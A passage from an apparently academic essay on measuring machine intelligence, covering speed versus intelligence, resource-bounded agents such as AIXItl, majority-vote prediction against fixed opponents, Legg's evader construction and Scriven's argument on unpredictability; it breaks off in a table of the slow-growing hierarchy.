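In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter asks whether faster computers would produce more intelligence or only run the same intelligence faster, and the answer depends on what becomes faster.

Suppose a computer simulates a society of intelligent programs along with their surroundings. If the computer runs everything twice as fast, the inhabitants notice no difference unless they can look outside, where events seem to have slowed down. Each makes the same decisions after the same amount of thought. Outside observers see twice as much happen per hour, but could in principle record the simulation and replay it at half speed.

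Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing the agent down. Hutter gives the example of colleagues who are slow to respond. If they answered sooner, you would have more information for each decision and might make better decisions. But you would also have less time to think about each piece of information, and there is presumably a limit to how much you could use.

If the agent becomes faster but its environment does not, it has more time to think between observations but receives less new information per hour of its own thinking. An observer in the environment should see its decisions improve. Braun's chess program had this kind of advantage in its second match against Stockfish. Hutter adds that extra computation helps only if the program uses it well, and that even then the program may run out of useful things to do with limited information.

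Whether an agent has become more intelligent can therefore depend on how we measure its resources, in seconds or in computation steps. If B moves to a computer that is a hundred times as fast, its score after one second rises from 0.3 to 0.9. Measured by time, B has gone from much worse than A to much better, even though its score for any given number of steps is the same.

Hutter also considers two programs that behave identically, except that one is faster. He suggests that if faster hardware does not necessarily mean more intelligence, the same could be said of a more efficient program that computes the same function, though he doesn't say outright whether the faster program is more intelligent.

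In Russell and Subramanian's framework, an agent that is still thinking counts as doing nothing. Imagine two chess programs that always choose the same moves, one in a second and the other in a minute. With two minutes per move, they get the same results against every opponent, but with ten seconds per move, the slower program loses on time. The faster program is therefore more capable only when there is a deadline that the slower one misses. It also leaves nine of the ten seconds unused. A programmer could use that time for deeper search, but the result would be a different program.

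In some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, two perfect players can differ only in speed. Hutter doubts that minds generally differ only in speed, since people seem to be more intelligent than dogs, not just faster. He concludes that it is hard to draw a clear line between speed and intelligence.

### Efficiency as a separate quality

Legg and Hutter leave resources out of their definition because they think including them would measure efficiency instead of intelligence. This is also an objection to these proposals. One can only seek the most intelligence per unit of computation if one can already measure intelligence separately from computation. The objection is especially strong for superintelligence, because a machine that needs a whole power station to outwit its rivals has still outwitted them, even if its score per kilowatt-hour is low.

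According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, psychologists similarly divide tests into speed tests and tests of potential. They put intelligence tests in the second group because some problems seem too hard for some people however long they have. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think this is probably true but doesn't show that time and intelligence are independent. A system that quickly finds a reasonable action and then improves it seems more adaptable than one that takes a long time to find anything useful. IQ tests also usually have a time limit, even if the score is reported without it.

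Other researchers define intelligence as a kind of efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems have to work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments operate. It acknowledges that time, computation, data and risk are all resources, but reduces them to a single measure, the number of actions needed to solve an environment on first contact. A system passes if it is at least as efficient as people, averaged over a private set of environments. This measure penalises blind trial and error. It also avoids comparing a brain's resources with a computer's, because people and machines both take actions. But it leaves out the computation between actions, so a program that computed for a week between two moves, or simulated millions of possible moves internally, could have the same action count as one that answered at once.

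François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) suggests that there may be no single resource that every test should count. It mainly defines intelligence by how efficiently a system uses information to acquire skills, but it lists alternatives for different purposes. If training data are plentiful but running the finished program takes a lot of computation, one might count the computation needed to run it. If training takes a lot of computation, one might count the computation used to produce the program. One might count energy for animals, and risk where gathering experience is dangerous. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

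The efficiency objection is a good objection to measures that divide success by resources used. Dividing by brain size would make Legg and Hutter's rat with human abilities far more intelligent than a human, which seems wrong. But a fixed limit doesn't have this effect. If the rat and the human both solve every problem within an hour, they get the same score under a one-hour limit, whatever their brain sizes and however early they finish. The score still measures how well they did, and the limit is only a condition of the test, like the time limit in chess. One can therefore accept that efficiency and intelligence are different and still hold that a score is incomplete without a stated resource limit. In the crossing-curves example, B's 0.9 measures success, not efficiency, but B gets that score only when it has a hundred seconds.

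## Whether more time and program length can beat any fixed opponent

Whether an agent A with enough time and program length can beat any fixed opponent O depends on the game and on what A knows about O. Braun's chess program beat a fixed opponent, Stockfish, only after it ran ten times as many searches per move. If more time and program length were always enough, no fixed opponent could be superintelligent without qualification, because someone could always raise A's bounds until A won.

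### When the agent knows the opponent's program

A fixed opponent O is easiest to beat when it is deterministic and A has a copy of its program. In matching pennies, A can then run the copy to find O's next bit and win every round. If O takes 1,000 steps to choose a bit, A needs those 1,000 steps plus the overhead of running one program inside another. If O's program is 500 bits long, A needs 500 bits plus a fixed number for the instructions that run the copy. A's time and length bounds therefore need to be only somewhat larger than O's.

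In chess, A has to search for a complete line of play that ends in a win, rather than only predict the next reply, because a good move may not help until much later. Hutter points out that when A knows a deterministic environment, and the possible moves and the number of cycles are finite, A can find the best behaviour by checking every possible sequence of moves. He adds that this unrealistic assumption makes the problem trivial.

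Beating a fixed opponent O by checking every line of play is trivial only in theory. O's program determines its replies, so the lines branch only at the turns of the agent A. If A has 30 possible moves at each of its 40 turns, there are 30^40 lines, or about 10^59. No computer could check that many, but the number is finite, so some finite time bound is large enough.

The winning line fits into 200 bits, because recording a choice among 30 possible moves takes about 5 bits. Once somebody has found the line, an agent that plays it from memory needs almost no time per move. It will win every game in which O starts from the same state, but lose to practically every other opponent. As with training in Hex, computation before the match replaces computation during it.

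Neither method works if there is no winning line, as against a perfect player of noughts and crosses, however long A searches.

When a winning line exists, A may have to depart from minimax, the textbook method for optimal play, to find it. Minimax picks the move with the best outcome, assuming the other player replies perfectly. Hutter notes that this is optimal only if both players are rational, and that a player who discovers the other's weaknesses can do better by deviating. In noughts and crosses, for instance, every opening move leads to a draw under perfect play, so minimax rates them equally. An agent that can run O's program will choose an opening after which O blunders.

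### One program among a million

A usually does not have O's program. If A is the pursuer in matching pennies and knows only that O is one of 2^20 (1,048,576) deterministic programs, it can run all of them in each round and predict the bit that most of them produce. After the round, A learns O's bit and discards every program that produced the other one.

For example, if 700,000 candidates produce a 1 and the other 348,576 produce a 0, A plays 1. If O also plays 1, A wins the round and discards the 348,576 candidates that were wrong. If O plays 0, A loses the round and discards the other 700,000. Each wrong prediction removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so after 20 wrong predictions only O's program can be left, because A never discards a candidate that has always been right. A therefore makes at most 20 wrong predictions, however long the match lasts.

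Machine learning textbooks prove the general version, in which K candidates allow at most log₂ K mistakes. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls the method the majority vote algorithm, and *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) calls it Halving. A is certain to be ahead after 41 rounds, and it wins at least 980 of the first 1,000. Its share of wins approaches 1, so it beats O.

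A has to run about a million simulations per round at the start. If each takes 1,000 steps, A needs roughly a billion steps per round, although the number falls as A discards candidates. How long A's program must be depends on the candidates. A short loop can generate them if they are all the 20-bit programs, but if they are a list of 500-bit programs with no pattern, A has to store the list, which takes about 524 million bits.

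A can save time, at the risk of more mistakes, by following a single surviving candidate instead of taking a vote. When that candidate is wrong, A picks another that fits everything O has done so far. Most rounds then take only one simulation, but each mistake may eliminate just one candidate, so A could make 1,048,575 wrong predictions. It would still win almost every round in the long run, but it might need more than two million rounds to be sure of a lead.

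Hutter's proven result for AIXI has this weaker form. When AIXI looks only one step ahead to predict a deterministic sequence of complexity K, it makes at most about 2^K errors. The bound is this large because the proof shows only that each error eliminates at least one program. Hutter strongly suspects that the true number is proportional to K but could not prove it.

The voting method also works for programs longer than 20 bits. Suppose A considers every program of at most l bits and cuts off any that takes more than t steps in a round. There are fewer than 2^(l+1) such programs, so A makes at most l wrong predictions against any deterministic opponent within those bounds. In matching pennies, this method therefore beats any fixed deterministic opponent once l and t are large enough to cover it. But A needs up to about 2^(l+1)·t steps per round, while the opponent needs at most t.

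Researchers have found a similar gap for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) studies matching pennies under another name. According to the paper, a theorem by Ben-Porath implies that A needs a number of states exponential in n to win consistently against opponents with n states. The paper also shows that n^(2n+2)·2^n states are enough, which is about 10^25 for ten-state opponents.

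The 10^25 states look less extreme in terms of memory, since about 83 bits can distinguish them. A ten-state opponent is defined by the bit it plays in each state and the state it moves to after each of the two possible results, which takes about 76 bits to write down. A therefore needs little more memory than it takes to record which opponent it is facing.

All these guarantees assume that O is one of the candidates. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that the majority vote algorithm fails once every candidate has made a mistake. A can instead give each candidate a weight and reduce it after an error, rather than discarding the candidate. If A halves the weights of candidates that err, the total weight falls by at least a quarter each time A predicts wrongly. If the best candidate errs c times, it keeps 2^(−c) of its original weight, so with 2^20 candidates A makes at most about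 2.41 × (c + 20) mistakes. If the best candidate is wrong in 100 of 1,000 rounds, A is wrong in at most 289 and wins at least 711. A is no longer guaranteed to win most rounds when even the best candidate is wrong in more than about a fifth of them.

### Mistakes that A cannot undo

In matching pennies, A can recover from a mistake. O may play differently after a loss, but A simulates O's program, which includes that reaction, and every round is worth the same. In some other games, a single mistake can decide the outcome.

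Hutter describes two environments that reward opposite first actions, and in both, the first action fixes every later reward. One can turn them into a game in which A faces one of two opponents, each of which has secretly chosen a different door. A wins all the remaining rounds if it opens the right door and loses them all otherwise.

An agent will always beat either of the two opponents if it knows which one it is facing, but no agent can be sure of winning without knowing. It has to guess, and more computation doesn't help because it has no evidence yet about which opponent it faces. The bound from the previous argument still holds, so with two candidates A makes at most one wrong prediction, but that one mistake is enough to lose the match.

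Less artificial games can have the same problem. In the repeated prisoners' dilemma, one opponent might cooperate until A betrays it once and then betray A forever, while another cooperates whatever A does. A can tell them apart only by betraying them, and if the opponent is the first kind, A permanently loses its cooperation. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* discusses such "vengeful strategies" and introduces a grace period to deal with them. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries*, by Freund, Kearns and colleagues (1995), looks for efficient learning methods in games where the learner's past actions can strongly affect what the adversary does later.

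Reward can also carry too little information. In another of Hutter's examples, only one of many actions is correct and the rest earn no reward. Similarly, an opponent might resign whenever A opens with a secret 20-bit code and win all other games. A can only try codes one at a time, so it may lose 1,048,575 games before it wins one.

Voting does not help against this opponent, because for any particular code, nearly all the candidates predict that it will fail, and they are usually right. A could correctly predict the results of all those 1,048,575 games and still lose every one. A limit on wrong predictions guarantees wins only in a game like matching pennies, where a correct prediction wins the game.

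But one method works in many other games. Suppose A plays a series of separate games, each with a limited number of moves, against one of 2^20 deterministic opponents. Assume that, whatever happened in earlier games, every candidate can still be beaten in the next one. A picks a candidate that fits the history, searches for a line of play that beats it and plays that line. If all the replies are as predicted, A wins the game, even if it has picked the wrong candidate. If a reply differs, A discards the candidate. This can happen in at most 1,048,575 games, and A wins all the others.

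A eventually beats the opponent with the secret code, which meets this assumption, but the opponents with the doors don't meet it because A cannot win after the wrong choice. Ordinary chess matches are closer to the first case, since if A loses its queen, it loses only that game and the next starts afresh. Hutter expects AIXI to learn chess in this way. At first it would lose every game and make many illegal moves. It would then learn the rules, how to delay defeat, and finally how to win, after which it would "henceforth beat all grandmasters". He calls this discussion informal, and he suggests giving the agent extra feedback if learning takes too many games.

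### How AIXItl chooses an action

The methods so far start from a list of possible opponents, whereas AIXItl starts from a list of possible programs for the agent. Hutter had first considered limiting the length and running time of the environments that AIXI considers. For chess, this guaranteed only that the agent would be superior to programs that search by brute force within time t, which are very poor players. AIXItl compares agent programs directly, which allows for cleverer programs.

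The basic idea is to run every short program for a limited time and use the best output. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. The difficulty is recognising the best output, and doing so within a limited time.

Hutter's solution is to require two outputs from each program in every cycle. One is an action and the other is a claim, which is an estimate of the total reward the program will earn from now on if it stays in control. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim. A useless program could output an enormous claim every time, so AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never overrate themselves. In symbols, program p has to satisfy

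w_k ≤ V_k(p), in every cycle k and after every possible history,

where w_k is its claim and V_k(p) is the future reward it would earn on average under AIXI's probabilities for the environments.

No program can compute V_k(p) exactly in general, but a program can compute a lower bound. It can simulate a few of the environments that fit the history and add up their weighted rewards. As long as rewards are never negative, leaving out the other environments can only lower the total. With more time, the program can include more environments and claim a value closer to the true one.

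The algorithm has a setup stage, which covers the first three of these steps, and a cycle that repeats for as long as the agent runs.

1. Generate every string of l_P bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs for which there is a proof.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. Change the remaining programs so that any that has not answered after t steps in a cycle makes a claim of zero and takes an arbitrary action.
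4. Run all of them on the history so far and take the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. Receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 4.

Here is an invented case with l = 100 and t = 1,000, where the claims are fractions of the highest possible reward.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps needed | Proof found | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 200 | No | 0.9 | Discarded for lack of proof |
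| 2 | 140 | 300 | Yes | 0.8 | Discarded as too long |
| 3 | 90 | 5,000 | Yes | 0.7 | Cut off, so its claim becomes 0 |
| 4 | 95 | 900 | Yes | 0.4 | AIXItl takes its action |
| 5 | 60 | 100 | Yes | 0.3 | Keeps running in the background |

In the next cycle program 5 may have the highest claim, and AIXItl will then switch to it.

### Theorem 14 and what it costs

Hutter's Theorem 14 applies to any program p that is at most l bits long, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of at most l_P bits that it never overrates itself. Under these conditions, AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p, which Hutter defines to mean that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as p's in every cycle and after every history. This holds because p is one of the programs that AIXItl runs, so the highest claim among them cannot be lower than p's.

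Ignoring constant factors, AIXItl takes 2^l·t steps per cycle and l_P²·2^(l_P) steps for the setup. With l = 100 and t = 1,000, the leading term is about 1.3 × 10^33 steps per cycle. A computer that performed 10^18 steps per second would need about 40 million years to choose one action. Each additional bit of l doubles the time, and 100 bits is a very short program. For one-kilobyte (8,000-bit) programs, 2^l is roughly 10^2408.

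The setup takes even longer. Hutter expects l_P to be much larger than l, because a proof about a program has to be longer than the program. With proofs of 1,000 bits, the setup takes about 10^307 steps, far more than the number of cycles any real agent could complete.

AIXItl generates and tests long programs, but its own program stays short. Its length grows only with the logarithm of l·t·l_P, so doubling t adds about one bit. A strict limit on that length would hardly restrict AIXItl, which instead uses a lot of time.

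The theorem therefore compares AIXItl with agents that have a much smaller budget. With t = 1,000, AIXItl takes around 10^33 steps per cycle to match the claims of agents that take 1,000. Hutter writes that the ideal agent would itself run within time t and be at least as intelligent as every other agent that does, but that such an agent may not exist. Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program has to run on the same machine as the programs it is compared with, so on the resource-bounded view it is a much better candidate for superintelligence than AIXItl.

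### High claims and actual wins

Theorem 14 ranks programs by the rewards they can justify claiming, which can differ from ranking them by their results. Suppose the history already clearly identifies O. One program would win 90 per cent of its games against O but can justify claiming a reward of only 0.2. Another would win 40 per cent and can justify claiming 0.3. AIXItl takes the second program's action, consistent with the theorem, and may then win far fewer games than the first program would have. So the theorem does not imply that AIXItl beats O, even if one of the programs it runs would.

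Hutter acknowledges that a program may produce good actions quickly but need an unreasonably long time to justify them. He doubts that sophisticated programs can find good actions without some justification, but he accepts that this justification may not translate into a provable estimate of future reward. There may also be programs that never overestimate their future reward, but for which this can't be proved or every proof is longer than l_P.

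KataGo shows how demanding the requirement is. Against Wang and colleagues' adversary, it usually overestimated its chances of winning until shortly before it lost its ring of stones. Its weights were frozen, so its estimates would have been much the same after a thousand such defeats. AIXItl would have to exclude a program that used these estimates as its claims, no matter how well it played against everyone else, because it would overrate itself.

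AIXItl can also earn less because it switches between programs. A claim describes what a program would earn if it stayed in control. Suppose program 1 claims 0.6 because it has a good plan that takes two moves. After the first move it claims only 0.1, which the rules allow because they forbid only claims that are too high. Program 2 claims 0.2, so it takes over and earns 0.2, much less than program 1 would have earned. Hutter mentions the related difficulty that each program must be able to continue what another has started. He compares this to taking over another player's chess game halfway through, and he expects fewer problems if the switch happens between games.

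The claims are also averages over all the environments that fit the history. A program that would decisively beat O in particular may therefore have a low claim until the agent has seen enough history to identify O, and a bad prior can keep the agent from ever making the moves needed to identify it.

A winning strategy can be very short and still be impractical to find. Hutter discusses RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime factors of a public number. An opponent could publish such a number and lose every round in which A names one of these factors. If the number had 2,048 bits, an agent that already had a factor could store it in about 1,024 bits and win every round. Hutter says that AIXItl could in theory find the factors once and for all if its setup were long enough, but that no practical amount of time would suffice.

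Hutter concludes from Theorem 14 that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, apart from a very large constant factor in time. But as he states elsewhere in the same paper, the program must be able to prove that its actions deserve high claims. AIXItl might not use a superhuman program among its 2^100 candidates if that program could not prove this.

### Attempts to improve on AIXItl

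Hutter thought that removing the factor 2^l without losing generality would almost certainly be very difficult in practice, but he pointed to a theoretical solution in another of his papers, *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. The algorithm in that paper searches for proofs that a program solves a given problem within a certain time, and gives most of its effort to the program with the best proven time limit so far. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) states its running time as

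5·T(x) + d·S(x) + c,

where T(x) is the proven time limit for a program on input x, S(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c are constants that do not depend on x.

Choosing AIXItl's next action is a well-defined problem, so the algorithm could be applied to it. If someone could prove that a fast program always makes the same choices as AIXItl, the algorithm would eventually find that proof and run almost as fast as that program. But if no such program exists, the algorithm cannot create one. The constant c also includes the time spent searching for proofs. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that the factor of 5 can be brought as close to 1 as one likes, but warns that the added constant may be huge. It says that constants above 2^500 make no sense in this universe and treats such methods as academic exercises. The objections about claims and wins remain, because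 a faster AIXItl would still choose the same actions.

In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2018) tries to remove the limits l and t. Katayama describes AIXItl as limiting the programs that model the environment, but it actually limits the agent's programs. The description fits an earlier construction that Hutter considered and abandoned. Katayama's alternative, UCAI, returns to AIXI's original formula and considers environment programs of every length, but only in programming languages whose programs always halt. These languages can simulate a Turing machine with any given time limit.

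UCAI can deal with infinitely many programs because the later ones have less and less weight. For instance, the programs it has examined so far might give one action a value of 0.62 and another 0.55. If all the remaining programs together could add at most 0.03 to either value, the first action is certainly better, and UCAI can stop. This procedure would never end if two actions had the same value, so Katayama adds tiny random amounts to the initial probabilities, which makes a tie practically impossible.

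UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl in the sense that it considers more environments, and it does not need proofs about claims. Its models include any opponent written in one of these languages from the start, so nobody has to raise the length limit l first. But each decision can take an enormous amount of time, and *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) objects that UCAI has the same computation-time problem as AIXItl. UCAI also has to guess which door to open, like any other agent.

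### Which version of the claim is true

If a deterministic opponent loses to some line of play, then some agent with finite time and length bounds can beat it, however strong the opponent is against everyone else. This follows from the simulation argument. Such a win is little evidence of the agent's intelligence, though, because the agent may contain nothing except the opponent's program or a list of winning moves.

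The more interesting claim is that one general method, which does not know O in advance, will beat any fixed opponent once its bounds are high enough. This is false. A perfect draughts player never loses, and the opponents with the doors defeat any method that guesses wrong. The claim is true for repeated matching pennies against deterministic programs, and for a series of other games under the following conditions:

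- O's program is deterministic and has fixed limits on its length and on its time per move, and A's l and t are at least as large. This excludes opponents that toss coins, and also those with enough time to simulate A.
- Whatever has happened in earlier games, some line of play still earns more than the break-even value against O in the next one.
- A includes O's program among its candidates and actually tests them, instead of avoiding some because of a bad prior.
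- A has enough computation to search for winning lines, and the series lasts long enough for A to make up for the games it lost while learning.

AIXItl has no such guarantee even when all four conditions hold, because the program with the highest claim may not beat O.

These conditions also allow an opponent to be beatable by some agent but far beyond any machine people might build. For an opponent of 100 bits that takes 1,000 steps per move, the voting method in matching pennies at first needs about 2.5 × 10^33 steps per round. That opponent may well be unbeatable for every existing computer. This doesn't contradict the argument for unlimited bounds, because existing computers have limited resources.

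## What happens when the opponent can simulate the agent

The methods for beating a fixed opponent O require the agent tested, A, to have enough time and program length to run O's program. If O instead has enough of both to run A's program, it can use the same methods against A.

### An evader that always wins

The construction comes from Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* In repeated matching pennies, let A be the predictor, which tries to match O's bit, and let O be the evader. If A is deterministic, O can contain a copy of A's program. In each round O runs the copy on the history so far, finds out what A is about to predict and plays the other bit. If p is A's program, O's bits are

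x₁ = 1 − p(empty history), x₂ = 1 − p(x₁), x₃ = 1 − p(x₁x₂),

and so on. A is wrong in every round.

Suppose A always predicts the bit that O has played more often, and predicts 0 when there is a tie. A first predicts 0, so O plays 1. A then predicts 1, so O plays 0. The counts are now tied, so A predicts 0 again and O plays 1. O alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and A gets every bit wrong, although almost any other predictor would soon learn the pattern.

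The evader needs only slightly more resources than the predictor A. Its program consists of A's program plus a fixed number of bits for running A and flipping its prediction. It doesn't have to store its own past bits, since it can recover them by flipping A's past predictions. If A's program has 500 bits and takes 1,000 steps per round, the evader might need 550 bits and 1,020 steps.

A second predictor can then contain a copy of the evader and, with perhaps 600 bits and 1,040 steps, predict it correctly in every round. A second evader of 650 bits beats this predictor, a third predictor of 700 bits beats that evader, and so on without end.

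The second predictor beats an evader that the first could not, but it may be worse against everyone else, because it only imitates one opponent. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* points out that this can be avoided, since from any predictor one can build another that learns to predict all the same evaders and at least one more. A predictor "learns" to predict an evader if it is always right from some round onwards. If each evader's bits form a fixed sequence, the new predictor can start by imitating the extra evader and switch to the old predictor's method after its first mistake, because one mistake doesn't affect whether it learns.

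In matching pennies, no deterministic program that always answers is superior to all others, because an opponent that knows its bit can always win by playing the opposite. This result depends on the game. In draughts, a copy of a perfect player does not help its opponent win, because no winning reply exists.

### How long a powerful predictor must be

Legg used the evader to answer the question of whether a short, elegant program could learn to predict every sequence that a computer can generate, or at least every fairly simple one.

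Some short programs can learn to predict very complex sequences, but no short program can learn all sequences up to a high complexity. A program that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that is eventually all zeros, even if it begins with a billion random bits. But suppose a predictor has 500 bits and the evader built from it has 550. The evader's sequence has a complexity of at most 550 bits, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong, so the predictor can't learn every sequence of complexity up to 550 bits. In general, a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant.

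This is compatible with the voting method, in which A simulates every program within its bounds, because a short evader can still be too slow to fall within those bounds. A voting program can be much shorter than the opponents it simulates. For example, a voting program of 1,000 bits might learn to predict every deterministic opponent of up to 10,000 bits that takes at most a million steps per round. The evader built from it would be only slightly longer than 1,000 bits, but it has to run the whole vote in every round. That takes vastly more than a million steps, so the voting program never simulates the evader fully.

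If opponents may take any amount of time, the predictor needs information that it can't compute. Legg shows that some program of roughly n bits can learn all sequences of complexity up to n. This predictor runs every program of at most n bits in parallel, but some of them get stuck and never produce another bit, and it has no general way to tell which. It therefore stores the number of programs that never get stuck, and stops waiting once that many have produced the next bit. For n = 100, storing this number takes about 114 bits. Nobody has a general method for finding the number, so Legg proves that the predictor exists without showing how to build it.

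Legg adds that the evader argument also applies to measures of complexity that count time or memory, as long as flipping a bit takes little of either. More resources can make a predictor superior to a larger class of opponents, but the evader built from that predictor is always outside that class.

### Scriven's unpredictable person

Philosophers had argued about this situation decades earlier. Michael Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) begins with predictions that defeat themselves. If an insurance company refuses to cover a driver because it expects another accident, the driver may take more care and prove the company wrong.

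A psychologist could avoid this problem by keeping predictions secret. Scriven argued that even secrecy fails under three conditions:

- The person chooses rationally between at least two options.
- The person cares more about making the prediction false than about which option to take.
- The person knows what information the predictor has, and can work out everything it implies before having to choose.

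Suppose the predictor's information correctly implied that the person would turn left. The person could work this out too and would turn right, so the prediction would be false. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or no prediction. He thought the same argument applied to computers, since one can easily program a computer to avoid being predicted. Even if physical laws determine everything a system does, that would not mean anyone could predict it.

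If the predictor works out the person's reaction and reverses the prediction, the person can duplicate that reasoning too and act against the final answer. Scriven also considered a third party who watches both of them. This observer can predict the person's choice if the person isn't trying to evade the observer or doesn't know what the observer knows. With only two options, the person can't evade both of two observers who make opposite predictions, because one of them must be right.

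### Two senses of "enough time"

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's argument has a hidden premise, which they call the Compatibility Premise. The premise is that a predictor can have enough time to finish its calculation while the person it is predicting, whom they call the avoider, also has enough time to duplicate that calculation. Scriven needs both conditions to show that the person is unpredictable in principle. If the predictor fails because it ran out of time, this shows only that it was too slow.

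In the matching pennies programs, suppose the avoider takes a steps, the predictor takes b steps, and running the other's program takes 20 extra steps. The predictor has enough time to simulate the avoider if b is at least a + 20, and the avoider has enough time to simulate the predictor if a is at least b + 20. Both conditions can't hold, because a would then have to be at least a + 40.

Scriven's premise is easy to accept by mistake because "both can have enough time" has two meanings. The first, which is true, is that a predictor can have enough time against any given avoider, and an avoider can have enough time against any given predictor. The second is that a predictor and an avoider can both have enough time in the same contest. Scriven's argument depends on the second meaning. Without it, whichever has more time wins, and if neither can finish, both must guess.

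Scriven could instead suppose that the avoider has no time limit and waits until it has worked out the prediction. No predictor with a time limit could then predict its choice. Lewis and Richardson object that the predictor could also have no time limit. If either finished calculating, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must go on calculating forever and the avoider never chooses. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

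### How good is the reply?

Lewis and Richardson give a weak reason for rejecting the premise. They see no reason to accept it, and they reject it because it leads to Scriven's conclusion. That would hardly persuade a supporter of Scriven.

A better argument applies to deterministic programs. Suppose the predictor and the avoider both finish without error. The predictor correctly calculates the avoider's bit, say 1. The avoider duplicates this calculation, finds that the prediction is 1, and plays 0. The prediction is therefore wrong, which contradicts the assumption. Brand and Dowe note that the reply implicitly depends on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no program can determine in every case whether another program will stop. Two programs that each wait for the result of simulating the other will never stop.

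Scriven's own theorem leads to the same conclusion. A complete description of a deterministic avoider implies what it will choose. If the description is true and the avoider does choose, the theorem's three conditions can't all hold. The avoider may be perfectly rational and determined to evade, so the condition that fails must be the third, that the avoider can work out everything its description implies before it has to choose.

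Scriven might answer that he claimed only this. He compares his result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that each system of a certain kind has its own unprovable formula, not that some formula is unprovable in every system. In the same way, each increase in the predictor's knowledge would leave new choices that it couldn't predict. This is the weaker of the two claims about unbeatable opponents, and Lewis and Richardson accept it. But a larger predictor also exists for each deterministic avoider, so the weaker claim doesn't make any particular person unpredictable. Elsewhere Scriven makes a stronger claim, that even the maximum possible knowledge could not support a prediction about an avoider.

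Scriven's argument does work when the predictor has to announce its prediction. The avoider then needs no simulation, and a program that does the opposite of whatever is announced will beat every predictor, however much computation the predictor uses. Scriven treats a secret prediction that the avoider can work out as equivalent to an announced one, but working out a prediction takes at least some of the predictor's computation, while receiving an announcement takes almost none. In matching pennies both players choose secretly, so the avoider has to do that computation.

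### Hibbard's measure

Hibbard bases his scale of intelligence on the same contest, which *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* (2008) describes as an arms race in computational resources. The time limit can grow as the game goes on, for example in proportion to the square of the number of rounds. For each such limit, some predictor can learn to predict every evader within the limit, and some evader can learn to evade every predictor within it. Hibbard's software experiments suggested that resources also decide the game for agents with much smaller budgets.

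To measure how fast the evaders' running times grow, Hibbard starts with a fixed list g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on of the primitive recursive functions. These are the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before each loop starts. They include sums, powers and much faster-growing functions. From this list he defines

f_m(k) = the largest value of g_i(j), for i from 1 to m and j from 0 to k.

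A predictor's score is the largest m for which it learns every evader whose running time eventually stays below f_m. The score is zero if the predictor fails at m = 1 and infinite if it succeeds for every m.

Suppose the list began with 10, n², 5n and 2ⁿ, where n is the number of rounds played. A predictor that learns every evader with a running time below n², but not every one below 2ⁿ, would score 3. Level 3 adds no evaders to level 2, because n² is larger than 5n once n exceeds 5. If 2ⁿ were moved to second place, the same predictor would score 1. The score therefore depends partly on the order of the list, which has nothing to do with the predictor. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, which Hibbard wrote with Samuel Alexander, calls this way of measuring growth somewhat arbitrary and keeps only the underlying idea.

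A predictor can achieve any finite level m by using the faster version of the voting method, which follows one surviving candidate at a time, with f_m as the time limit. The predictor considers one more program in each round, so it needs no fixed limit on the length of O's program.

A predictor with an infinite score can still be beaten. Some computable functions eventually exceed every primitive recursive function. A predictor that uses one of them as its time limit gets an infinite score, but the evader that contains a copy of that predictor wins every round against it. Hibbard's list doesn't include this evader because its running time grows too fast.

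There is also no general method for calculating the score. Alexander and Hibbard describe a predictor that predicts 1 while running another program in the background, and switches to a much better method if that program stops. This predictor scores higher than one that always predicts 1, but only if the program stops. A general method for comparing two predictors' scores would therefore solve the halting problem.

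### Why the number system matters

Alexander and Hibbard argue that real numbers are unsuitable for measuring how fast functions grow. Suppose each function gets a real number, faster-growing functions get larger numbers, and the numbers have no upper limit. Then there are functions f₀, f₁, f₂, … such that the number for fₙ is greater than n. Let g(k) be one more than f₀(k) + f₁(k) + … + f_k(k). Then g eventually exceeds every function on the list, so its number must be greater than every whole number, which is impossible for a real number.

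The same problem can occur with predictors. One predictor might cope with running times up to n, another with n², another with n³, and so on. If each step adds at least one point to the score, no finite score is left for a predictor that copes with 2ⁿ, which eventually exceeds all of these powers. Alexander and Hibbard suggest that machine intelligence in general might be like this, with one machine significantly more intelligent than every machine in an infinite series, each of which is significantly more intelligent than the one before.

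Scores could still be real numbers if the scale had a maximum, as it does in universal intelligence. There are only countably many programs, so all their running times would fit between 0 and 1. But the scores in an endless rising series would then have to get closer and closer together, even if each improvement were as important as the last.

As one alternative, Alexander and Hibbard use big-O notation, which computer scientists use to group running times. A predictor belongs to the class O(n²) if it learns every evader whose running time is eventually at most some constant multiple of n². This is clear and familiar, but it places each predictor in many overlapping classes instead of giving it a single score. For example, a predictor in O(n³) is also in O(n²).

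Another alternative uses ordinals, which extend counting beyond the whole numbers. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. In what mathematicians call the slow-growing hierarchy, each ordinal corresponds to a function:

| Ordinal | Function of n |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
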